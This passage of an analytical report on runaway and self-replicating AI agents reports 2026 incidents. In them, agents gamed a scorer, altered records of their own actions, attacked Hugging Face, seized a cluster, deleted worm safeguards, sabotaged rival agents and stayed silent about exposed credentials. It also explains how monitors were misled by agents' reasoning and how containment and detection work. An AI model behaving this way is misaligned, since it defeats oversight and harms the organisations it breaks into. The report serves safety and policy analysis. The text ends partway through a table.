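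Within hours, the agents found a general method of working out the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting those flags. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got the flag. Most of what the agents did over the next few days, including the attack, was an attempt to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't have.

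They tried to swap the software they had been given for easier versions, to interfere with the scorer, and to alter the records of their own actions. They turned to Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding answers or other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. (An agent could have several motives.)

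Many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part, but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it.

### How the agents divided the work

The agent that received the first agent's notes became the main coordinator of the attempts to fool the scorer. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents took charge of the attack on Hugging Face and assigned agents to separate parts of it.

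The agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared equipment. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). The system often worked badly. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Others ignored requests to pause and interfered with one another's work.

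Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. For example, an agent could arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. The coordinator told other agents to recruit participants who had little of their budget left, and the recruiters sometimes pressed reluctant participants to keep their promises. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

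Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents with a shared forum looked for flaws in 15 open-source programs. They found 266, using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21, using 6.5 million. But about half of the flaws the forum group found were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw.

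So a forum doesn't necessarily make agents much more efficient at work that divides easily, but in the July incident it let them do things that isolated agents can't, such as using login details that another agent had found, or learning from an experiment that had ended the run of the agent that tried it.

### Why the attack faded

Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many agents stopped on 12 July. Agents from two batches that had started at different times stopped together, and none had discussed running out of budget then, so some outside process probably shut them down. The agents coordinating the attack were among those that stopped. The attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer, so the remaining agents also had less reason to continue. Activity had fallen a long way by the time Hugging Face locked the agents out the next day.

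Agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July some gained full control of a research cluster. According to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day, after an alert about unusual activity.

### What grew

People decided how many agents there were. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, and the number on the board rose when new batches started on 10 and 11 July. The agents themselves spread the goal of fooling the scorer, along with methods and access.

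At first, the number of agents that had posted on the board grew about as fast as a computer worm spreads. It rose from 1 to 53 in three hours, doubling about every 31 minutes, while the Code Red worm doubled every 23 to 26 minutes. Over the next three hours, the number of agents rose only to 76, a doubling time of nearly six hours. Only agents that were already running and happened to find the board could join, and few of them may have been left, just as Code Red ran short of servers to infect.

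The agents' activity resembled replication in other ways. An agent that joined could recruit more, and the shared work outlasted the agents that had begun it. Habits also spread by copying. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea and explained it to others. The practice spread, and at least one agent adopted it after inspecting another agent's mailbox. After 13 July, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the earlier group's method of signing messages to prove who had sent them.

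But no agent produced another agent. An agent that joined was already running, and its weights were the same before and after. The group could never be larger than the number of agents OpenAI had launched, and it depended on OpenAI to keep them running. Premise 2, that growth feeds on itself, was therefore true only up to a limit that people had set. Premise 4, that there is no single point at which people can stop the process, was false, because OpenAI could end the runs. OpenAI took so long to end them because it didn't know what was happening.

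Self-replication would remove that limit, but it would also require agents to move weights, find suitable hardware and install software. Most of the replicating agents in the laboratory failed at these steps. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested reached about 20 machines in a week on a network full of planted weaknesses, while the message board reached about 1,200 agents in five days without needing them to copy themselves. Companies already run many agents, so for now a harmful goal can probably spread faster among agents that people have started than through agents that have to copy themselves.

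### How much to read into the incident

OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The seven questions it agreed on with the investigators did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the agents doing the reading had lied. Some transcripts also contained false entries, though the ones the investigators found were small tests.

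The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. The account of the agents' motives is less reliable because it is based on classifications that nobody had time to check in detail.

In Cotra's personal view, July's events felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the typical known case of AI cheating six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or found an answer file. The takeover Cotra has in mind would begin with agents running secretly inside an AI company. They would bring later, more capable models into the group, weaken the systems meant to detect them, and gain control as the company handed over more of its work. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step by about February 2027.

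Other commentators see the incident as an engineering failure. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar calls it a systems problem more than an alignment problem and would like an account of it in the dry style of an air-crash report. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, argues that describing the agents as if they were people protects OpenAI's technical blunders from scrutiny.

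OpenAI's own experiments support the engineering view. The agents in July had neither the harness nor the instructions that OpenAI's customers get. When OpenAI repeated the test with both, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents.

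The critics are right that the goal came from a badly designed test. Solvable tasks or a properly sealed sandbox would probably have prevented the attack. Their claim that the incident was an outlier is less convincing, because OpenAI's agents had been building message boards since May. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also describes three related cases in which a Claude model got unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a test, and Anthropic later found a fourth.

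Cotra's 50 percent is an impression, and there is no scale for measuring it. The scenario is weakest on motive. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and their reasoning contained very little about hiding from people, whereas a secret group inside a company would have to hide from people for months. Cotra answers that the agents could easily have aimed to deceive people instead of a scorer. They may have had the ability, but the incident gives little evidence that agents would choose that aim.

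### Agents with conflicting instructions

The July agents mostly cooperated. In August 2026, Anthropic reported what Claude agents did when their instructions conflicted. The researchers told three agents running on the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 trials with each model, and each trial lasted up to four hours.

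With every model tested, the agents soon treated one another's work as deliberate obstruction. They locked one another out of the machine, wrote programs that kept shutting down a rival's software, and disguised their own. Their job was ordinary programming, and no user had asked for any of this. Some of the code they used for sabotage was self-replicating malware, but the agents themselves did not multiply, and there were still three of them at the end.

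Trials with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98 percent of the time, while most of those with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or not at all. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to decide. More capable agents were not reliably more peaceful, since some of the most capable ones locked the others out before negotiating. In several trials, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers then gave up the jobs their users had set them. This ended the fight, but the agents had decided among themselves which user's instructions to follow.

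The researchers designed the conflict and used only Claude models, so the results don't show how often agents fight in normal use. But Anthropic says it based the test on behaviour it had seen in real deployments.

Agents can also do damage without being hostile. In another of the experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. Many wrote programs that retried 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Retrying more often makes sense for a single agent, but agents running on the same model tend to act alike, and together they flooded the system.

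### Why teams neglect problems

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that a group of agents often notices fewer problems than one agent would. They asked Claude agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

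The agents had to choose between safety and cost because the two goals were incompatible. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445. The researchers measured safety by the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 or less for the two weakest. The gap did not grow with model capability on a second task, building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation. There Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12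 to 17.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix it when they did. Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. The difference shrank to 4 points when the researchers controlled for those three behaviours.

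A statistical adjustment like this can't prove what caused the gap, and on the news task the same behaviours explained much less of it. The researchers got better evidence by changing how the teams worked. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams' results back into the range of a single agent's.

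The agents in the July incident neglected problems in a similar way, even though they went far beyond their assigned tasks. The investigators searched all the agents' transcripts and found between three and six agents that had thought of alerting a person. None of them did so, and one reasoned that it wasn't its task to report exposed login details. Adding more agents to a group is therefore a poor safeguard unless one of them has the job of alerting people to problems.

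### When no single agent is at fault

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made a more general version of this argument in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process carries on in much the same way whichever agents perform its parts. Critch gives wars and economies as obvious examples. In an economy, if one baker closes, another sells the bread. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, explained in a comment (as tkgilbert) that we can learn more about the outcome of such a process from roles like producer and consumer than from the particular companies that fill them.

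In one of Critch's stories, companies use AI to automate their management. The most automated companies outcompete the others and trade more and more with one another, some supplying materials or electricity and others building machines. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. The web keeps expanding and uses up resources that people need to live, even though no company sets out to harm anyone or has to copy itself.

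The usual objection is that a fully automated company could join the same trade and be just as efficient while still doing what its shareholders want, which includes staying alive. Critch answers that every company is under competitive pressure to produce, whoever runs it. A company might serve its shareholders well and still cause pollution that falls mainly on other people, and if it held back, it would lose business to a competitor that didn't.

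Courts, regulators and customers already deal with problems of this kind. A court can fine a company or seize its property, and customers can stop buying from it. For Critch's story to happen, most of these checks would have to weaken at about the same time. Customers would lose influence if the companies sold mainly to one another, and owners would lose it if they could no longer follow the decisions made in their name. Courts would have to become unable or unwilling to enforce the law against companies everyone depended on. This could happen, but probably over years, as businesses and governments came to rely on the web of companies, so people would have a long time to object.

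The July incident is a small and imperfect test of the idea. Some roles passed easily from one agent to another. The first agent handed its work to a successor, and different agents took over when the attack on Hugging Face began. But the attack shrank quickly once its coordinators and many other participants stopped, so it was not very robust.

If a process does not depend on any one agent, removing agents one at a time will not stop it. Shutting down the agent that started the message board would have achieved little, since the others could have carried on without it, but OpenAI could have closed the board to all of them. A court order against one company in a production web might only send its business to a competitor. A rule that binds every company, like a pause in trading across a whole exchange, would avoid that problem unless the companies could move to a country without the rule.

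## Could anyone tell that it was happening?

Somebody would probably notice a large population of copies, because every copy runs on someone's machine. They are less certain to notice early, or to understand what they have found. In July 2026, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that the intruders were its own agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic's models had also got into three organisations' systems, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.

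### Where the signs would appear

| Where to look | Who can look | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of an agent's actions and reasoning | The model's developer | What the agent did and the reasons it wrote down | Copies running on other people's machines |
| Network traffic | Data centres, companies and internet providers | Very large transfers, such as weights leaving a data centre | Copies of the harness alone, and weights downloaded from a public website |
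| Cloud accounts and payments | Compute providers and banks | Customers who can't prove who they are, or whose spending grows without explanation | Stolen machines, and customers with convincing documents |
| Load on the machine | Its owner | A processor working hard for no known reason | Machines that are always busy or that nobody checks |
| Reports from victims | Companies, security firms and police | Damage, and the tools an intruder left behind | Break-ins nobody notices, and often whether the intruder was a person |

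Weights leaving a data centre are the easiest of these signs to spot, because the files are so large. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. An agent could send a stolen file slowly to attract less attention, but if each copy took a month to send, the number of copies would grow slowly too. Network monitoring is much less useful against open-weight models, which many people download for ordinary reasons, or against an agent that copies only its harness, which may need to send just 50 kilobytes.

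People noticed the Morris worm within hours only because a design mistake filled each computer with copies and overloaded it. A company might notice a graphics processor running at full power all night, but hardly anyone checks the load on a TV box.

Some agents would be hard to spot even on a closely watched network. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on AI risk, points out that an agent with legitimate access can collect data, passwords and influence through steps that are each permitted. The agent also has no social life in which colleagues might notice something odd.

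Growth makes hiding harder. Suppose that each copy has the same small chance, h, of somebody noticing and reporting it on any given day. If the population starts with one copy and grows at a rate b per day, the chance that nobody has reported any copy by the time there are N of them is:

e^(−h(N − 1)/b)

If a population doubles every three days, b is 0.231. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of being reported each day (h), there is an even chance of a report by about day 12, when there are 17 copies. If the copies are a hundred times harder to notice, the even chance comes at about day 32, when there are 1,600. Better hiding delays that point by less than three weeks, but the population is nearly a hundred times larger by then.

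The formula is optimistic in assuming that the copies are independent. Copies of one agent would probably hide in the same way, so a method that fooled one owner might fool most of them. And an owner who found a strange program might delete it and tell nobody.

### Checking who rents the compute

Banks have to verify who their customers are, a duty known as know-your-customer. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out compute. A provider would identify each large customer and the people who ultimately own it, check the details against government registers, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. The provider would not have to look at a customer's data or code, because it bills by the hour and already knows how much compute each customer uses.

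In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider an AI model that behaves like a worm and seeks more compute to replicate. They want providers to make sure that anyone renting compute is a legitimate legal entity. An AI agent isn't one, so it would have to borrow or invent an identity.

But Egan and Heim's main scheme would probably miss such an agent. It covers compute used to train models, not to run them, and applies only above a threshold, which they suggest setting at the amount needed to train a model like GPT-4. They estimate that an order that size would cost tens of millions of dollars. At $36 a day each, as in the earlier example, about 760 agents would have to run for a year to spend even $10 million. Egan and Heim also mention adding lighter checks on all cloud customers, which would be more useful against a small population of copies.

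The US government has since moved toward identity checks, but mainly to control foreign access to American chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The AI policy database AGORA lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. A January 2026 rule allows some chip exports to China only if the recipient has rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026).

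A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop people getting round existing export restrictions.

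These rules are meant to identify where a customer comes from, but catching a runaway agent requires finding out whether the customer is real. A data centre that has to trace a customer's parent company may learn both. But the rules are not designed to find an agent using a stolen American identity.

An agent that copies only its harness needs an account with a model provider, so the provider's checks on its users matter too. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a policy due to take effect on 8 July 2026 lets Anthropic ask for a selfie and a passport or driving licence. It applies only to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned. Users had already criticised how long Persona, which does the checks, keeps people's data.

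One of Anthropic's own incidents was a small test of weaker checks. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. To register, it needed an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number and failed. Then it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked, and registered. The checks slowed it down, but one lax provider was enough to defeat them. A passport requirement would have been harder to meet, but much more intrusive for everyone else.

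Cost is another objection. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. They expect their scheme to be cheap because it would affect only a few very large customers, but it would lose that advantage if providers had to check everybody. Customers can also evade a threshold by splitting their orders, as some bank customers did when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000. Others may use shell companies or move to countries with looser rules.

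Know-your-customer (KYC) checks on compute are a defence against agents that pay for their compute, the kind METR analysed. They do little against worms, which run on stolen machines where no identity check applies.

### Labelling agents and recording what they do

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) assesses three measures for tracking AI agents: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier tells whoever deals with an agent that it is an AI system, and possibly which one. It is broader than a watermark in text or images because it also covers the agent's use of outside tools and services. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urges governments to support standards for identifiers, so that people know which developer is accountable for an agent.

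If a cloud provider saw the same identifier on a hundred new accounts in a week, it could tell that one agent was behind them. But an escaped agent would have a strong reason to drop its identifier or use a false one. Identifiers could still help if nearly all other agents had them, because an agent without one would stand out. That would require adoption even by people who run open-weight models on their own computers and have no provider to issue an identifier.

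Logs are more useful for working out afterwards what happened. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their own activity in detail, which makes them in some ways easier to follow than human workers. But agents act at a speed and scale that ordinary monitoring can't handle.

A detailed log of a personal assistant's work also records its user's life in detail. Chan and colleagues discuss this problem and the power such data could give whoever holds it. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) describes some protections, such as letting users delete logs after a set period or not recording inputs and outputs at all. But these protections also remove evidence. Anthropic found one of its incidents more than six months after it happened, and a rule that deleted logs after three months would have erased the record of it.

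### What Anthropic's first search missed

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had identified the three incidents it made public on 30 July. The earliest happened in April.

In each case, Claude was doing an exercise that involved breaking into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that had built the tests, had left a connection open. Neither company knew about the connection until the search.

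In August, while Anthropic's staff were gathering transcripts for METR to review, they found another set in which the model had internet access. This set included a fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it had relied on AI agents to search the records because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agents missed the whole set, so the error was in finding the transcripts rather than in judging their contents.

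Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's records contain few other incidents of the same kind, but weaker evidence about other kinds. A copy running inside the company's own network might leave no public address in its transcript, and the initial scan would then miss it. Tests run by other organisations may not be in Anthropic's records. AISI, not Anthropic, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of AISI's tests.

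Nobody noticed the four incidents at the time because Anthropic's monitoring focused mostly on its internal coding agents. For most tests, it ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts, and it says that tests run by outside firms were the biggest gap. It has since built a classifier that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access as they happen. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, although their builders already knew what that behaviour looked like.

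### Records that an agent can influence

A monitor can miss an attack even when it has the complete record. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts after the event, would have caught three of the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the attack as harmless. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

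Monitors should still consider a model's reasoning. In another incident, an unreleased research model broke into a real company's system, realised that the system was real, and stopped. The monitor caught this only because the model had written about the harm it had done. The monitor flagged nothing when it was given the actions alone. It is probably safer to run both kinds of check and investigate when either raises an alarm.

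People can misread the reasoning too. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about the attack, it was more willing to admit possible harm when they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

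Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence, but other agents have tried. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents at leading AI companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of those agents tried to hide what they had done. The agents in the July attack tried to alter records of their own actions. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage to swap it.

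A record that an agent could have changed is weak evidence that the agent did nothing wrong. Someone else should therefore keep a separate record that the agent can't access. A network log on another machine shows whether data left the network, and a compute provider's bills show how many hours the chips ran. If these records differ from the agent's own log, someone should investigate.

Hugging Face's forensic analysis is a good example of a second record because it did not rely on OpenAI's transcripts. It counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. However, the agents had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and might have been able to alter logs stored there.

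Whoever reviews the records also needs some independence. Anthropic used Claude to review Claude's transcripts, and the outside investigators of the July attack relied on a model that had taken part in it. METR wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to read complete transcripts, question staff and run the models themselves. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and employees for at least eight weeks.

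### Is detection falling behind?

Ritika Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and that people can't contain or control what they can't see. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, she notes that AI companies did move quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents.

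The delays support her claim. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three incidents and more than six months to find the fourth, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in July.

However, most of Anthropic's delay came from not looking. Once it looked, it found three incidents in about a day, using records it already had. Detection can also be fast when somebody sets it up beforehand. PyPI's own security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour, and nobody there needed to know that an AI model had written it. But by then 15 computers had installed the package, and Mythos 5 had obtained passwords from one of them.

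A network that blocks all outbound traffic can stop an agent that nobody has noticed, so Verma's claim that people can't contain what they can't see is too strong. But people need some form of detection to know whether the block is working. Anthropic and Irregular both thought their test environment was sealed, and for months neither checked well enough to find out that it wasn't.

Her argument is most convincing for copies that have fully escaped, which Sourbut still classes as hypothetical. Anthropic could reconstruct its incidents because the models ran under its control and left transcripts. A developer would have no transcripts from copies running on stolen machines, and would rely on reports from compute providers, the machines' owners and victims.

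## Could such a process be contained or shut down?

People have the best chance of containing a self-replicating agent before it escapes, while one organisation controls every machine it runs on. Once copies are spreading through other people's computers, defenders have to slow the copying or remove copies faster. If copies are all over the world, most remaining options are slow or extremely destructive.

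### Before escape

Guan and colleagues had to keep their own worm from escaping the laboratory. They had built it to gain administrator control of computers, which would let it switch off any safeguard on the same computer. They therefore decided to run the containment controls where the worm could not reach them.

Each computer in their test network was a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a physical server. A program called a hypervisor runs the virtual machines and controls what goes in and out of them. Software inside a virtual machine can't change the hypervisor unless it finds a serious flaw in it. The researchers set up four layers of protection outside the virtual machines:

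1. A filter blocked all traffic leaving the virtual machines unless a rule specifically allowed it.
2. When the worm tried to download software from the internet, a separate server answered with files that the researchers had saved beforehand.
3. The physical servers could not send anything to the internet either, in case traffic got past the filter.
4. The worm would not start without a permit from a service on the host, so nobody could launch it by accident on an ordinary laptop.

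Guan and colleagues had also put weaker safeguards in the worm's own code, and the agents bypassed them. One was a list of machines that the worm must not attack, but an agent sometimes found the list and deleted the address it was about to target. Another safeguard checked that each new copy was running inside a virtual machine. A fault in the check stopped copies from starting on some machines, and on several occasions the parent agent found the check and removed it. Nobody had told the agents to do either. No copy left the test network, because the outer layers did not depend on the code the agents could change.

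Enforcement from outside can have gaps too. After the experiments, the researchers found that one of their filter rules would have let the worm send messages to a few services on the host. They considered this a minor risk because the worm could not have received a reply. The mistakes at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were simpler and more serious. OpenAI's sandboxes all used the same software store, and Anthropic's test environment had an internet connection that nobody knew about.

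Isolation also can't help with weights that a developer has already published. The developer can close the download page, but it can't delete other people's copies, and anyone who has one can upload it again. Releasing a safer version doesn't stop the old one from working. The developer therefore has to judge the risk before publication. Afterwards, defenders can only protect the computers on which copies might run.

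### While copies are spreading

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) used simulations to estimate how quickly and how widely defenders would have to act to contain a worm like the 2001 Code Red worm. The simulated Internet had 360,000 vulnerable machines, and each copy of the worm tried 10 random addresses a second. Defenders learned of each infection after a fixed delay. They then either blacklisted the infected machine, ignoring all traffic from it, or used content filtering to block any message containing a pattern that identified the worm.

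The researchers ran each simulation at least 100 times. They judged a defence by the share of machines infected after 24 hours in a run worse than 95 percent of the others, because a system designed for average outbreaks would often fail.

If every network took part, blacklisting kept infections below 1 percent only when the delay before blocking was under 20 minutes. In the growth model, a copy trying 10 addresses a second finds one of the 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses about every 20 minutes. If defenders block it sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, and the outbreak dies out. Content filtering allowed a delay of up to two hours, because detecting one copy was enough to block them all.

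Faster worms left defenders much less time. When each copy tried 100 addresses a second, defenders had to react within 3 minutes if they used blacklisting, or 18 minutes if they used filtering, to keep infections to 10 percent.

Moore and colleagues then considered what would happen if only some networks took part. When customers in three-quarters of the internet's networks filtered traffic at their own borders, with a two-hour delay, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. It infected less than 5 percent when the 40 largest internet providers did the filtering, since most traffic passes through them. But if the worm was ten times as fast, even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18 percent, however quickly they reacted, because it spread through the roughly 0.3 percent of routes between networks that bypassed those providers.

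An AI worm would probably give defenders more time. If its population doubles every three days, each copy takes about 4.3 days on average to produce another, compared with 20 minutes in the simulation. Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half of its test network, though they expect faster hardware and more efficient models to shorten that time.

Content filtering would probably work less well, however, because it depends on every copy sending something recognisable. Moore and colleagues note that filtering is no better than blacklisting if each copy looks different. An agent that writes new attack code for each target comes close to meeting that condition.

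### Patching, separating and locking out

Patching, or installing updates that fix known flaws, reduces the number of machines that can host a copy. It also slows the copying, because each copy takes longer to find a vulnerable machine. It doesn't remove copies that are already running. If an owner wipes an infected machine without fixing the flaw, another copy can infect it again.

Segmentation divides a network so that each machine can connect only to the machines it needs. This slows copying because each copy can reach fewer targets. Guan and colleagues call their own test network a worst case because every machine could reach every other.

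Revoking credentials, such as passwords and access keys, can lower the copying rate and raise the removal rate. Copies can no longer use stolen passwords to get into new machines. If a copy depends on a rented server or a company's model, cancelling its account stops it.

In one laboratory run, Guan and colleagues accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with their worm. An agent found the passwords and shared them with the other copies, and the worm spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut the copies down by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords, passed them on to its new copies and set off a second wave. If the researchers had changed the passwords first, the surviving copy would have had to break into each machine again. In two other runs, an agent set its new copy to restart automatically if stopped. Removing copies by hand was therefore unreliable,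 even for people who had built the worm and owned the whole network.

Patching is less effective against a worm that can devise new attacks. WannaCry, a worm that disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, relied on a flaw that had been patchable for months, and machines with the patch were safe from that attack. Suppose instead that each machine has three possible weaknesses, and owners have independently fixed each weakness on 80 percent of machines. A worm that can exploit only one weakness can enter 20 percent of the machines, but a worm that can exploit all three can enter 49 percent (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). To get back to 20 percent, owners would have to fix each weakness on about 93 percent of machines. They may also have little time, since attackers exploited one of the flaws in Guan and colleagues' test within 10 hours of that flaw's publication in 2026.

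Network segmentation remains more useful, because an agent can't attack a machine it can't connect to. It could still attack the equipment that separates the network's parts, or use a connection that people need to keep open. OpenAI's shared software store provided such a connection.

### Conficker

Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers starting in November 2008, is a good example of what defenders can do after a worm has spread worldwide. Microsoft had released a patch weeks earlier, but one security firm estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 people who fought the worm.

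Each infected computer tried to contact 250 internet domains a day to look for new instructions. The worm generated the domain names with a formula, so anyone who had studied its code could work out the list in advance. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers and the organisations that manage domain names formed an informal group that registered or blocked the domains before the worm's author could use them.

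The worm's author responded in February 2009 with a version that would choose from 50,000 new domains a day, starting on 1 April. The group had less than three weeks to arrange blocking with more than 100 countries. It blocked most of the route the author was using, but nearly a million computers had already received the new version. According to *Conficker Summary and Review*, a presentation by ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, the worm also began using a peer-to-peer network. Infected computers in such a network pass updates directly to one another, so blocking domains does not stop the updates.

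The group considered its main success to be keeping the worm's author from taking control of the infected computers, and most of those interviewed agreed. Its main failure, it thought, was the clean-up, since millions of computers remained infected. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found nearly a million still infected six years after defenders had cut the worm off from its author. National clean-up centres made no measurable difference. The Register (2015) quotes their finding that other differences between countries, such as how many people used unlicensed software, explained much more.

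pewpewpew (2015), in *vintage botnets*, a forum post, quotes a passage from the same paper that puts the median fall in infections at 37 percent a year. This is equivalent to removing about 0.13 percent of the copies a day. In the earlier worked example, with a population that doubles every three days, people would have to remove more than 23 percent a day to stop the growth.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Conficker's victims had little reason to hurry. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers saw no point in cleaning up a worm that nobody controlled. People would probably act faster if copies were taking over their graphics processors or stealing their money. But the machines infected with Conficker still posed a risk, since about 284,000 of them also had GameOver Zeus, another malicious program.

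Blocking the domains worked because Conficker relied on instructions from a person. AI copies that carry their own weights can operate without outside instructions, so a similar block would not disable them.

### Drastic measures

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, considered three ways a government could respond if a dangerous AI system were already running all over the world. The United States might be able to carry out each of them alone and at short notice.

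| Option | Expected effect | Collateral damage | Vermeer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
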